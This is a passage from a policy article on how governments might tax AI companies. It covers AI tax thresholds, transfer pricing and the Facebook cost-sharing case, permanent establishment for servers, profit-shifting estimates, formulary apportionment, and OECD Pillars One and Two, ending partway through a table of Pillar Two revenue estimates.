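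A developer could stay below the threshold by using a more efficient design, such as one that sends each piece of text through only part of the model. It could also train a small model on the answers of someone else's large one, because the definition does not specify whether the large model's training counts. Or it could stop training just short of the threshold and leave customers to finish it.

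To account for rising efficiency, the bill requires the Treasury to adjust the threshold every year to keep it equivalent to 10^25 operations at the time of enactment. But this replaces a number that engineers can check with an estimate that companies will dispute. If a given quality of model needed a third as much computing each year, the threshold would fall to about 4 × 10^23 operations after three years. Training to that level would cost about $0.5m at the same chip price, which many small developers could afford.

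The bill therefore adds a second condition, that the company's gross receipts from AI exceed $200m a year. Receipts are simpler to audit than profit. The bill counts companies under common control as one, so a group cannot get under the threshold by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. A listed company could still split into two independent companies with the same thousands of small shareholders, which would generally not count as under common control. A company near the threshold could also delay sales until January.

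The company still has to decide which receipts come from AI. The example company is 150 times over the threshold, so this decision doesn't change whether it is covered. But a software company with $1bn of sales and an assistant built into its product might owe nothing if AI accounts for 19% of its sales, and owe half its shares if AI accounts for 21%.

The bill also covers companies that few people would call AI companies, because it includes businesses "related to" AI data centres and to the computers and network equipment inside them. A manufacturer of network switches could meet both conditions without training a model. Many companies would therefore be covered even if they kept their training below 10^25 operations.

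A third threshold depends on why a company uses AI. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax that would normally fall on companies selling AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax in the same way, so the company running the model would pay if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs". An insurer that replaced 100 claims staff with a downloaded model would clearly meet this test, and one that used it to cut overtime by ten minutes a day might too.

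The insurer could avoid the test by letting staff leave without replacing them and recording that it had adopted the model to improve accuracy. A new insurer that opened with an AI claims department would have no workforce costs to reduce. It could take customers from the older company and cause the same job losses without owing the tax.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that companies can escape most such boundaries by relabelling systems or changing their design slightly. Taxing AI activities encourages a company to call its activities something else, while taxing everything an AI company does encourages it to split up. One option they discuss is that the tax could cover all of a company's data-centre activity if it advertises an AI product. Companies would then have to weigh impressing investors against avoiding tax, and the rule would probably lead them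 to take the word "AI" out of their advertisements.

### Can tax law live with rough boundaries?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can define the thing to be taxed. "What counts as one robot?" he asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He has the same doubt about tokens, which developers can divide and rearrange. He argues that a tax without an identifiable base is in trouble.

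Companies already count tokens to work out what to charge their largest customers, as an op-ed in The American Prospect points out. This only partly solves the measurement problem, because companies could change the definition of a token once tokens were taxed. Casar says his bill would tax the higher of tokens or AI revenue for this reason, in an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

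More broadly, tax law has long relied on rough boundaries. The United Kingdom has taxed North Sea oil profits separately since 1975 by means of a ring fence, a rule that treats oil production as a separate business even when the same company also refines oil or sells petrol. Losses from the company's other businesses cannot reduce its oil profits. When the producing business passes oil to the company's own refinery, its taxable profit is calculated using a market price for the oil, whatever price the company recorded in its books. The ring fence has lasted for half a century despite the incentive to move profit out of it. By November 2024 the rate on oil production profits had reached 78%, against 25% for ordinary company profit, so moving £100 of profit out of the ring fence would save £53 in tax.

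However, oil profit is easier than AI profit to separate from a company's other profit. An oil field has a location and a licence, and crude oil has a quoted price. A model has no fixed location, and a company that keeps its best model for its own use has no sales to set a price by. Tokens from a public model do have a price, and a tax authority could require a company to use that price when dividing profit between its own businesses, but the authority would have to decide how much to discount it.

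The British rule stops other businesses' losses from sheltering oil profits, but at present AI makes the losses and other products make the profits. A fence would therefore raise money only if it stopped AI's losses from sheltering those other profits. On the example company's tax return, full expensing gives AI a loss of $24.75bn under the second method of dividing costs, and the other software a profit of $6.75bn. Taxed together, they owe nothing. With a fence, the software business would owe $1.42bn, but the AI business, like a start-up with no other income, would have deductions it could not use. If the company instead divided its whole tax loss in proportion to sales, both businesses would show a loss and the fence would raise nothing.

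Sanders's bill would go further and split mixed companies. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to stop all other business, and it could not share directors with other companies or lend them money. The software company would then buy its tokens from a separate supplier at a real price, which would settle how later profits are divided. The companies would still have to divide existing staff and patents, and AI businesses funded by advertising would have to find other investors by the same deadline.

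Research tax credits show how much a vague definition can cost. Governments give them for activities that advance knowledge, so companies have an incentive to describe ordinary work as research. The UK tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for 17.6% of the cost of its research reliefs in 2021–22, about £1.3bn. The government tightened the rules and kept the relief. An AI tax could still work with a similar error rate, though the errors would come from companies describing AI as ordinary software.

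### The case for taxing all profit

These boundaries don't matter if the government taxes all profit the same way. The example company's book profit is $6bn whether AI earned $4.5bn of it or lost $0.75bn. Holtz-Eakin takes this view, arguing that AI is a new way to generate income and that governments can still tax income and consumption.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel add that a special tax on AI has two conflicting purposes, to slow the use of AI and to raise money. The more it reduces the use of AI, the less it has left to tax, so a tax that raises a lot of money has probably done little to slow AI down. They would tax income from capital more effectively, whatever its source.

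They rely on a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modelled several ways AI might affect the US budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of the economy today to 175% in 2056. AI lowered the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points in every scenario, but debt still rose from today's level. The reduction was largest when workers lost their jobs to AI and the savings went to people at the top, whereas in the insurer example the government lost money. Part of the explanation may be that wealthy owners can face a higher combined tax on company profit than a clerk pays on wages, as the insurer's top-bracket shareholders did. If the government taxed the new capital income at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its present share of the economy.

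Groups that otherwise disagree support general rules. Leddy found that neutrality, the idea that tax should not favour one kind of investment over another, was a common theme among experts across the political spectrum. The groups differ on what the rules should cover. The Tax Foundation defends expensing, while ITEP also wants to tax gains on AI wealth as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

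Casar objects that profit may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI sales would grow as AI replaced workers, so a tax on those sales would raise money when the government needed it. That is a good reason to tax AI use if the aim is to pay for lost jobs. The insurers that passed all their savings on to customers would owe no extra tax on profit, but the government could still tax their suppliers' AI sales.

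The corporate tax would also have to grow a great deal to replace taxes on work. The CBO expects payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and the corporate tax $404bn, according to Bloomberg Government. Replacing a tenth of payroll tax revenue would take a 45% rise in corporate tax revenue. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told the same publication that the corporate tax already fails to reach large multinationals, so governments need something new even if AI is an ordinary technology. Agreeing on what counts as AI would not solve this problem, because a multinational can record its profit in another country.

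## In which country is the profit made?

Legally, a multinational is a collection of separate companies, and each government taxes the ones in its jurisdiction. An AI model may have developers in California, servers in Sweden and a paying customer in Brazil. To divide the profit, tax authorities look at what the group's companies charge one another.

### Prices inside a group

Most countries require a group to set its transfer prices at arm's length, that is, at the prices two unrelated companies would have agreed. This works reasonably well for routine services, because independent firms sell similar ones. If an independent data-centre operator earns its costs plus 10%, for example, the group can pay its own operator the same. The remaining profit goes to the group company that owns the technology, which need not employ the engineers.

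Suppose a subsidiary in a country with a 12.5% tax rate holds the right to sell the example company's AI abroad. It collects the $4bn of foreign sales and pays its American parent a fee for the models and computing. Every $100m cut from the fee moves that much profit from a 21% rate to a 12.5% rate and saves the group $8.5m in tax. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, suit this arrangement because they have no fixed location and usually no market price.

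The example company would do better to wait before moving profit abroad. It has an $18bn tax loss in the United States, so an extra $100m of profit there adds no tax this year, although it uses up deductions that the company could have carried forward. The same profit in the subsidiary would incur $12.5m of tax immediately. A group has a reason to move profit abroad once its losses at home run out. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to start using tax havens then, as older technology companies have.

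The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes the model for most tax treaties, tightened its guidance in 2015 so that a company that merely holds legal title to technology should earn little from it. The profit should go where people develop the technology and control the risks. That would keep much of an American lab's profit in America, but a corporate group can still agree in advance that a foreign subsidiary will pay for part of the development and own part of the result.

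### Buying in before anyone knows the value

US tax law calls such a deal a cost-sharing arrangement. The subsidiary first buys the existing technology, usually paying in instalments. It then pays a share of each year's research costs, in proportion to its expected share of the benefits. In return, it owns the results of the research for its own territory.

Suppose the example company made such a deal at the start of the year, when it was worth $400bn. Foreign customers provide a tenth of its sales, so for simplicity we value the foreign rights at a tenth of the company, or $40bn. By the end of the year the company is worth $700bn and the rights $70bn. The $30bn increase belongs to the subsidiary. If the profits that investors expect arrive, the United States will have given up tax worth about $6.3bn at its 21% rate.

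If the company's value had halved instead, the subsidiary would have overpaid, and the United States would have taxed payments for profits that never came. Unrelated investors often make such bets, but here the group is on both sides of the deal, knows more about the technology than any tax inspector, and chooses the date. A company with large losses can also use them to offset the subsidiary's payments, so selling early may produce little US tax. The drawback for the company is that a tenth of its research deductions move abroad, where each dollar deducted saves 12.5 cents in tax instead of 21.

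How an AI company's profit is split between countries depends a good deal on whether pay in shares counts as a research cost. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld a rule that it does. *Meta Must Share Option Costs Post-Altera, IRS Says* (Moses, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, now relies on that ruling to add roughly $3bn to the 2017–18 income of Meta, the owner of Facebook. If all $6bn of the example company's pay in shares went to researchers, the rule would add $0.6bn a year to the subsidiary's bill.

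### What was Facebook worth outside America in 2010?

Facebook made this kind of deal in September 2010, while it was still a private company. The details are public in Judge Cary Douglas Pugh's 2025 U.S. Tax Court opinion, *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. Facebook gave its Irish subsidiary the rights to its platform everywhere except the United States and Canada, a territory with about 384 million of its more than 500 million users. It chose Ireland partly to reduce its tax rate. The Irish holding company that took the rights had no employees, while the operating company below it had nearly 200. The holding company's stated place of management was the Cayman Islands, which has no corporate tax.

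Facebook had put about $34m of capital into the holding company. For 2010 the Irish side owed roughly $100m in royalties, of which it paid $5m in cash and the rest with an IOU.

Facebook valued the foreign rights at $6.3bn. The IRS put them at $13.9bn in 2016, raised that to $21.2bn a month before the trial, and argued for $19.9bn after it. Share sales and other estimates at the time put the value of the whole company at around $30bn, so the foreign rights were worth about a fifth of Facebook by its own figure and about two-thirds by the IRS's post-trial figure.

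Pugh accepted the IRS's method. It starts with the profit the Irish subsidiary could expect under the deal and subtracts what it would have earned if it had only licensed the technology and sold advertisements. The difference, converted to its value in 2010, is the price of the rights. Pugh rejected most of the numbers the IRS had put into it.

| | IRS | Facebook at trial | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
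| Facebook's worldwide revenue in 2013 | $10bn | $8.1bn | $8.1bn |
| Discount rate on profits under the deal | 14.44% | 19.36% | 17.7% |
| Irish subsidiary's return for selling advertisements | costs plus 8% | 21.3% of revenue | costs plus 13.9% |
| Value of the rights | $19.9bn | $6.3bn | about $7.8bn |

The court left the final value to be computed from its rulings. The $7.8bn figure comes from *A Tale of Two Wins*, a summary by the accounting firm Weaver.

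The gap in revenue arose because Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's finance staff to raise their 2013 forecast from $8.1bn to $10bn. The original figure covered advertising and payments, and the staff had tried to choose one that the company was as likely to miss as to beat. To reach $10bn, they added $1.9bn of "other revenue" with no product behind it and almost no costs, which gave it a profit margin of 94%. Zuckerberg testified that the aim was to push employees to create new things.

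The IRS could fairly reply that Facebook had given the $10bn plan to its board and in 2013 had told the IRS it was the most likely outcome. But Pugh preferred the witnesses who had made the forecast, and also pointed out that Goldman Sachs, when considering an investment a few months after the deal, had cut the 2013 figure to $6.8bn for its own use. Actual revenue was $7.9bn. Another reason to leave out the $1.9bn was that Ireland was already going to pay for part of the research into future products, so charging it upfront for products nobody had thought of would have made it pay twice.

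The discount rate mattered because most of the profit lay far in the future. A billion dollars due in ten years is worth $260m today at the IRS's rate, $196m at the court's and $170m at Facebook's. The IRS's expert added three percentage points for the risks of a young private company, based only on personal judgment. Facebook's experts used data on venture-backed companies, including a chain of teddy-bear shops. Pugh described "fishing through the record" for something in between, and chose the rate that Facebook's accountants had used in the original tax documents.

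A higher return for selling advertisements has the opposite effect, because it leaves less of the subsidiary's profit attributed to the rights. The IRS based its 8% return on contracts with Facebook sales companies that bore no risk of loss. Facebook based its return on outside resellers, who worked with large advertisers and could not use Facebook's automated system. Pugh chose the middle of a range of returns for independent advertising and marketing companies.

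The IRS's expert argued that a subsidiary with so little capital could not really carry the risks it had accepted. Pugh replied that the subsidiary had committed itself to carry them, and that the IRS had not argued that the deal lacked economic substance. So an AI company's new subsidiary may take a large share of future profit even if it has little money, provided that the group prices the deal properly.

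The IRS also tried to check its answer against the price of Facebook's shares, but Pugh drew no conclusion from the comparison, partly because share prices often differ from the value of expected profits. US rules include a method based on market value, but it requires shares that trade regularly on an exchange. The IRS could try it on a deal that a listed company such as Anthropic makes now, but not on one made before the listing.

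### Can the tax authority use hindsight?

Meta's revenue was $56bn in the first quarter of 2026, so the disputed $1.9bn is now about three days' worth. The trial concerned what people could reasonably expect in 2010, but Congress has also required that the income from transferred technology be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". Under the rules applying this requirement, the IRS can reopen a price if the subsidiary's actual profits are worth more than 1.5 times what it invested, with exceptions for events that nobody could foresee. The example company's subsidiary, which paid $40bn for rights worth $70bn, could exceed that limit.

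Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain (2025), in *Facebook Decision Enables IRS To Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta*, argued that Meta's victory might prove Pyrrhic for this reason. A month later the IRS sent Meta a bill for 2017 to 2019. Meta (2026) put it at $15.89bn plus interest and penalties, before offsets, and said the largest item concerned the 2010 deal. Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reported that the IRS's original bill for 2010 had been only $1.73m, because the royalties had barely begun.

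Meta calls the new bill a "do-over" of a case the court has already decided (Moses, 2026, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). The IRS answers that the ruling does not prevent adjustments based on later events. Meta's position is fairer to companies, since the IRS reopens deals that succeeded but a company cannot reopen those that failed. The IRS's better argument is that companies choose which technology to move and when, so the deals it sees are likely to include many successes.

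Neither case is over, and the final tax is still unknown sixteen years after the deal. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025) reported that the two sides accused each other of misreading the 2025 opinion when they tried to calculate the tax from it. At the end of March 2026 the court had still not entered its decision. Either side may appeal once it does. In August, according to Olivo's *Meta Can't Force Stipulation Of Facts In $16B Tax Court Fight* (2026), the two sides were arguing over which facts from the first trial to accept in the second.

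Facebook moved the rights back to the United States in 2020. US law now taxes profit from serving foreign customers at a reduced rate of about 14%, so holding technology abroad saves less tax than it used to.

Transfer-pricing rules can also fail for reasons that have little to do with valuation. They protect a country's revenue only if its government wants to apply them, and a small country may gain more from hosting a multinational than from taxing it. Two Irish-registered Apple companies, for example, assigned most of their profit to "head offices" that had no staff or premises, and no country taxed that profit. The European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect up to €13bn from Apple. Ireland and Apple both challenged the order, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024.

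### Does a server count as a presence?

A country cannot normally tax a foreign company's business profit unless the company has a permanent establishment there. Under the OECD model treaty, this is generally a fixed place of business, or a person who regularly makes contracts on the company's behalf. The OECD's commentary on the treaty accepts that a server, unlike a website, can be a permanent establishment because it is a physical machine, even if nobody works beside it.

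Two conditions limit this. First, the company must have the server at its own disposal, which means owning or leasing it and running it. If the example company rents computing from a cloud provider in the foreign country, the provider has a presence there and the example company generally does not. Second, the server must do a central part of the business. Delivering a model's answers to paying customers would probably qualify, while storing a backup copy would not. Countries disagree even when both conditions are met, and Britain holds that a server alone never gives a company that sells online a presence in the country.

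A company's presence may bring a country little tax. Suppose the example company put a tenth of its new servers in the foreign country. Depreciation, electricity and upkeep might cost $700m a year. If the site had no engineers, the tax authority would probably treat it like a hired data-centre operator. Facebook Ireland paid its parent costs plus 10% for data hosting, and at that rate the taxable profit would be $70m. The government might give up even the tax on that profit, because countries compete for data centres. Harshberger (2026) noted in *IRS Swings Back at Meta, India Delivers* that India's 2026 budget offered data centres tax relief.

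The customer's country usually collects no tax on the profit, because a company can sell tokens there without having servers or staff there. Treaties generally class a payment for using software as ordinary business income, which only the seller's country may tax, and a business customer deducts the payment from its own profit. If the example company opened a local sales company with $200m of costs and paid it those costs plus 8%, as Facebook did in Australia, the country could tax $16m of profit on $4bn of sales.

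*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models the consequences for a country, such as Britain, that imports its AI. The foreign owner collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the economy's output. Corporate tax and taxes on robots and tokens largely miss this fee, and foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. Only a tax on local revenue, or on the payment as it crosses the border, captures the money. The size of the effect depends on the assumed fee, and the model assumes from the start that the technology is abroad, but current treaties create the same mechanism.

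Countries with large markets can collect more tax than the treaty rule suggests. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills* (2026) reports that Meta paid $884m of income tax in Brazil in 2025, $652m in India and $567m in Ireland. Countries outside the OECD often tax cross-border payments that OECD members do not, which may partly explain the Brazilian and Indian figures.

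### How much profit moves?

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, gives the best-known estimate of shifted profit, based on comparing firms' profits with the wages they pay. Suppose local firms in a low-tax country earn 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms there pay $10bn of wages and report $60bn of profit. At the local ratio, the foreign-owned firms would have earned $4bn. The paper counts the other $56bn as shifted and uses trade and investment statistics to work out which countries lost it.

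By this method, multinationals shifted more than $600bn in 2015, or 36% of the profit they made outside their home countries. Wier and Zucman later put the figure at $969bn for 2019, and the EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, put it at about $1 trillion for 2022. The share has stayed close to 36%, although the OECD's campaign against profit shifting began in 2013.

The main objection is that the benchmark compares firms in different industries. Foreign-owned firms in Ireland make drugs and software, while local ones build houses and run shops, so some of the gap in profitability would exist without any tax planning. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson also found that US statistics can count a subsidiary's profit twice, once in the subsidiary and again in the holding company above it. Correcting for this reduced one estimate of the US loss from about a third or more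 of corporate tax revenue to less than a tenth. The correction applies less to Tørsløv and colleagues, who mostly use other data. The $1 trillion is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the profit that tax planning has moved. A precise figure would require agreement on where the profit belongs, and the Facebook trial shows how hard that is to reach even for one company.

### Dividing profit by other rules

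Governments could ignore transfer prices and use a fixed formula to divide a group's total profit among countries. American states already divide companies' US profits this way. Many used to weight property, payroll and sales equally. Most now use sales alone, because a tax based on payroll or property discourages companies from hiring and building in the state.

The example company makes a tenth of its sales in the foreign country. Under a sales formula, that country would tax a tenth of the $6bn book profit, or $600m, and the United States would tax the rest. If the foreign country also had 1% of the payroll and none of the property, the older formula would give it 3.7%, or $220m. The result also depends on which measure of profit governments agree to divide. Under US tax rules the group has a loss of $18bn, and the sales formula would assign $1.8bn of that loss to the foreign country.

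Under a formula, the customer's address matters instead of the subsidiary's. A group could exploit this by selling to an independent distributor in a low-tax country, which would resell the tokens elsewhere. The customer's location can also be unclear, as when a bank with its head office in Dublin buys tokens for staff in São Paulo. Governments would also have to use the same formula, or some profit would be taxed twice and some not at all. The European Commission first proposed a common formula in 2011, but EU governments have never agreed to it.

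A destination-based cash-flow tax falls where the customer is. It combines full expensing with a border adjustment. A government taxes sales to customers in its own country, whoever the seller is, and allows deductions only for costs paid there. It exempts exports. A royalty paid to an Irish subsidiary would not be deductible, so the group would gain nothing by raising it.

The foreign country would tax the $4bn of sales, less the $200m spent on the local sales company, leaving a base of $3.8bn. That is far more than the profit on those sales. If the company sells everything else at home, the United States would exempt the $4bn and deduct $57.8bn of costs from the other $36bn of sales, leaving a loss of $21.8bn. The two results add up to the same $18bn loss as before. The base is profit only when added up across the world, while each country taxes something closer to local consumption minus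 local wages.

This design is the most robust of the three against profit shifting because customers are hard to move, but it is also the most awkward politically. Exporters would have tax losses every year and would need refunds, which for the example company would be $4.6bn at a 21% rate. Trading partners could object that allowing a deduction for local wages but not for imports discriminates against foreign goods. Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed such a tax in 2016, and retailers who sell imports helped to defeat it the following year.

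**Pillar One**, an OECD plan, would leave transfer pricing in place and move part of very large companies' profit to the countries where their customers are. It would cover groups with more than €20bn of revenue and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of their profit above that 10% margin would go to those countries in proportion to sales.

The example company's book profit is $6bn, a margin of 15%. Subtracting 10% of its revenue, or $4bn, leaves $2bn. A quarter of that is $500m, and the foreign country's one-tenth share is $50m. If the accountants expected the servers to last three years instead of five, book profit would be $2bn, the margin would be 5%, and the country would get nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic would now pass the revenue test but fail the profit test.

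| How the foreign country taxes the $4bn of sales | Amount it taxes | Tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules, no local presence | $0 | $0 |
| Present rules, local sales company | $16m | $4m |
| Pillar One | $50m | $12.5m |
| Formula using property, payroll and sales | $220m | $55m |
| Formula using sales alone | $600m | $150m |
| Destination-based cash-flow tax | $3.8bn | $950m |

Negotiators published a draft treaty for Pillar One in October 2023. It could not take effect without the United States, where many of the companies have their headquarters, and US ratification would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. The OECD missed its June 2024 signing deadline, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. The other half of that deal, a 15% minimum tax, did not need a treaty, and many countries had already adopted it. Austria,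 Britain, France, Italy and Spain had promised to drop their taxes on digital companies' local revenue once Pillar One began, but that promise lapsed when the deadline passed.

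## What does a minimum tax on profits catch?

Pillar Two, the half of the global deal that survived, leaves profit in whichever country a group has recorded it and is meant to ensure that some government taxes it at 15% or more. The United States has two minimum taxes of its own. CAMT applies to the largest companies' book profit, and the other applies to the income of American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Pillar Two and CAMT both start from book profit because taxable profit is easy to reduce. A plain 15% tax on the example company's $6bn book profit would raise $900m. Pillar Two and CAMT would collect none of that, because both allow for full expensing.

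### Pillar Two, step by step

Pillar Two covers groups with worldwide revenue above €750m in at least two of the previous four years. The tax depends on the profit in each country, so an AI lab that loses money overall can still owe tax on a profitable foreign subsidiary.

For each country, the group adds up the book profit of its companies there, with some adjustments, and the income taxes on that profit. Tax divided by profit gives the effective rate. If the rate is below 15%, the group owes the difference on its profit there, after subtracting an exclusion for staff and equipment:

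top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − exclusion)

Suppose the example company's subsidiary in the country with a 12.5% tax rate earns $1bn and has no staff or equipment. It pays $125m in ordinary tax and $25m in top-up tax. Moving $100m of profit there from the United States would now save the group $6m instead of $8.5m. Pillar Two reduces the gain from shifting profit, but companies can still save tax by moving it out of countries where the ordinary rate is above 15%.

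The Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* sets out the order in which countries can collect the top-up tax. The country where the group recorded the profit goes first, if it has a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's country can collect under the income inclusion rule. If neither country collects, other countries where the group operates can share the tax under the undertaxed profits rule. They divide it according to where the group has employees and tangible assets, as Tax Notes (2023) explains, and they can also apply the rule to low-taxed profit in the parent's country.

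If a tax haven refuses to collect the tax, other governments can collect it instead, and the company may pay the same amount. Barbados, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the United Arab Emirates have all introduced a 15% domestic top-up tax. But the rules give no priority to the countries where customers are. The country where the example company makes $4bn of sales would collect nothing unless the group had staff, equipment or low-taxed profit there.

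### Why full expensing triggers no top-up

The example company pays no US corporate tax on its $6bn book profit, but its effective rate under Pillar Two is 15% because the rules also count deferred tax.

The company has deducted $24bn more for its servers on its tax return than in its books, so it records deferred tax on that amount. It also records the future benefit of its $18bn tax loss. American companies calculate both at 21%, but they count at no more than 15% under Pillar Two.

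| The example company under Pillar Two | $bn |
|---|---|
| Book profit | 6.0 |
| Tax payable this year | 0 |
| Tax postponed on the servers, 15% of $24bn | 3.6 |
| Future benefit of the tax loss, 15% of $18bn | −2.7 |
| **Tax that counts** | **0.9** |
| **Effective rate** | **15%** |

The negotiators intended this result. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains that immediate expensing changes only when tax is paid, and that counting deferred tax prevents expensing from causing a top-up tax. Without this treatment, Pillar Two would take back part of the benefit of expensing from any company that bought a lot of equipment, even if it later paid the full 21%.

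A company loses the credit for some other deferred taxes if it has not paid them within five years. HMRC's *Calculating the effective tax rate*, guidance from the British tax authority, exempts from this limit any tax postponed through deductions for equipment or research. So a company that keeps buying servers can postpone the tax indefinitely, and Pillar Two will still treat it as paid. The effect can be large, as at Amazon, whose worldwide tax charge for the first half of 2026, all of it deferred, was 23% of its profit before tax.

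The rules also reduce the effect of other differences between book and taxable profit. A group can use its tax deduction for pay in shares instead of the smaller expense in its books. Unrealised gains on holdings of 10% or more in another company do not count as profit. Gains on smaller holdings are included, but the deferred tax on them also counts as tax. The $300bn gain of the example company's own shareholders is outside the base because it is not the company's profit.

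### Payroll, servers and the place to build

Pillar Two has more effect on profit in tax havens, where there may be no ordinary tax to postpone. Even there, the group can exclude profit equal to a percentage of its payroll plus a percentage of the book value of its tangible assets. *Transitional relief for substance-based income exclusion*, the schedule in British law, sets these at 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of tangible assets for 2026. Both percentages shrink each year until they reach 5% in 2033.

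Suppose a subsidiary in a zero-tax country holds servers with an average book value of $20bn and earns a profit of $2bn. If we ignore the small exclusion for its few staff, the group can exclude 7.4% of the servers' value, or $1.48bn, from the minimum tax. It pays a 15% top-up tax on the remaining $0.52bn, which comes to $78m, or 3.9% of the subsidiary's profit. Without the exclusion, it would pay $300m.

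At a required return of 8%, the normal return on $20bn of servers is $1.6bn, only slightly more than the amount excluded. For a data centre in 2026, Pillar Two therefore comes close to a tax on rent alone. Once the exclusion rate falls to its final 5%, the group could exclude only $1bn and would owe $150m. Michel (2026) likewise argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the tax now falls mostly on profit from intangibles such as software and patents, but will fall more on physical investment as the exclusion shrinks.

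Few ordinary data centres would earn $2bn on $20bn of servers. An operator paid cost plus 10% to run a tenth of the example company's new servers would earn only about $70m a year. Those servers would have an average book value of $2.7bn, giving an exclusion of $200m, nearly three times the profit. The host country could therefore exempt the profit from tax entirely without triggering a top-up.

A company that only ran servers could not use the other $130m of the exclusion. But if the group also recorded profit from its AI models in that country, the exclusion would protect $130m of that profit too and save up to $19.5m of tax. The rules so give a group a reason to build data centres where it already records its profit.

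The incentive is modest, however. For servers that last five years, the exclusion can save a group roughly 2.7% of the servers' price, close to the 2.9% that full expensing is worth in the United States. The price and supply of electricity will usually matter more. A country can offer a larger incentive by also having a low ordinary tax rate, but Pillar Two reduces that advantage for any profit above the exclusion.

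### The new allowance for tax incentives

Since January 2026, groups have also been able to count some tax incentives as tax paid. The incentive must be generally available and must depend on how much the company spends or how many physical goods it produces. A credit for buying servers could qualify. A low tax rate on whatever profit the company makes could not, and neither could expensing, which does not need this treatment.

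There is a cap, which EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026) gives as 5.5% of payroll or of the depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is greater. A group can instead choose a cap of 1% of the assets' book value.

Suppose the group moves the $20bn of servers to a country with a 15% tax, and they depreciate by $4bn a year. The subsidiary owes $300m on its $2bn profit, but the country gives it a $220m credit for equipment spending, equal to 5.5% of depreciation. The subsidiary therefore pays $80m, an effective rate of 4%. Before 2026, the group would have owed a top-up of 11% on the $0.52bn outside the exclusion, about $57m. Under the new allowance it owes no top-up, because the $220m counts as tax paid.

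The country has given up $220m and kept the data centre. Governments are therefore competing through subsidies linked to investment instead of through tax rates. That seems better than competing for paper profits, because the company has to build something to get the money, but governments still give up revenue to attract data centres.

### Side by side with the United States

The allowance was part of a package that 147 countries and territories agreed to on January 5, 2026. The package was mainly meant to settle a dispute with the United States, which objected to other countries taxing American companies' profits under the undertaxed profits rule.

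Under this **side-by-side agreement**, groups with an American parent can opt out of the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for years beginning in 2026 or later. Their liabilities for 2024 and 2025 stand. Other countries can no longer tax the profits those groups earn in the United States, or in a third country that chooses not to collect the minimum tax.

American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes, which a country charges local companies on the profit they record there. The agreement does not limit a country's right to charge these taxes. A government must apply its domestic top-up equally to American and other groups if it wants other countries to recognise it. The home country must give a credit for the tax on the same terms as for other foreign taxes.

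To qualify for the exemption, a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on book profit, and a broad tax on foreign subsidiaries' income. There must also be no "material risk" that its multinationals will pay less than 15% overall, at home or abroad. The United States was the only country listed as qualifying when the agreement came out.

Amazon's 1.4% US tax rate in 2025 can be compatible with that last condition because the OECD's test assesses a country's multinationals together. The test also makes allowance for some incentives and, unlike ITEP's calculation, counts deferred tax. An individual company can therefore pay very little without putting its country's exemption at risk.

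Critics argued that the agreement exempts powerful multinationals and makes the loss of billions in revenue permanent, according to RegFollower. The Fair Tax Foundation, a British group that certifies companies for responsible tax conduct, calls the agreement an "ugly compromise" but thinks the critics exaggerate. It expects the minimum tax to raise perhaps 25% to 30% less than earlier estimates, citing official assessments of a 26% loss in the Netherlands and 30% in Britain. It also reports a complaint from the opposite side, by the Cato Institute, that the agreement constrains future US Congresses, which would have to keep the present taxes to keep the exemption.

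The size of the loss depends on how many countries collect their own top-up. Ireland, where American technology and drug companies pay much of the corporate tax, stands to lose little. Its finance minister expects the 15% rate to bring in €5bn next year and €3bn a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Swissinfo reported that experts doubt Switzerland's minimum tax will raise the 1.5bn to 3.5bn francs a year that the government had expected, partly because of the American exemption.

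The agreement's signatories have promised to review it by 2029 and look for signs that groups are moving their headquarters or profits to take advantage of it. They have agreed to act if they find any, but they haven't agreed on what they would do.

### How much has Pillar Two raised?

The OECD estimates that Pillar Two raised €79bn to €109bn ($90bn to $124bn) in 2024, its first year, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. That is 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. The OECD had earlier forecast that the tax would eventually raise $155bn to $192bn a year.

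| When the OECD estimated | Extra revenue, share of world corporate tax |
|---|---|
| 2020, for Pillars One and Two together | about 4% |
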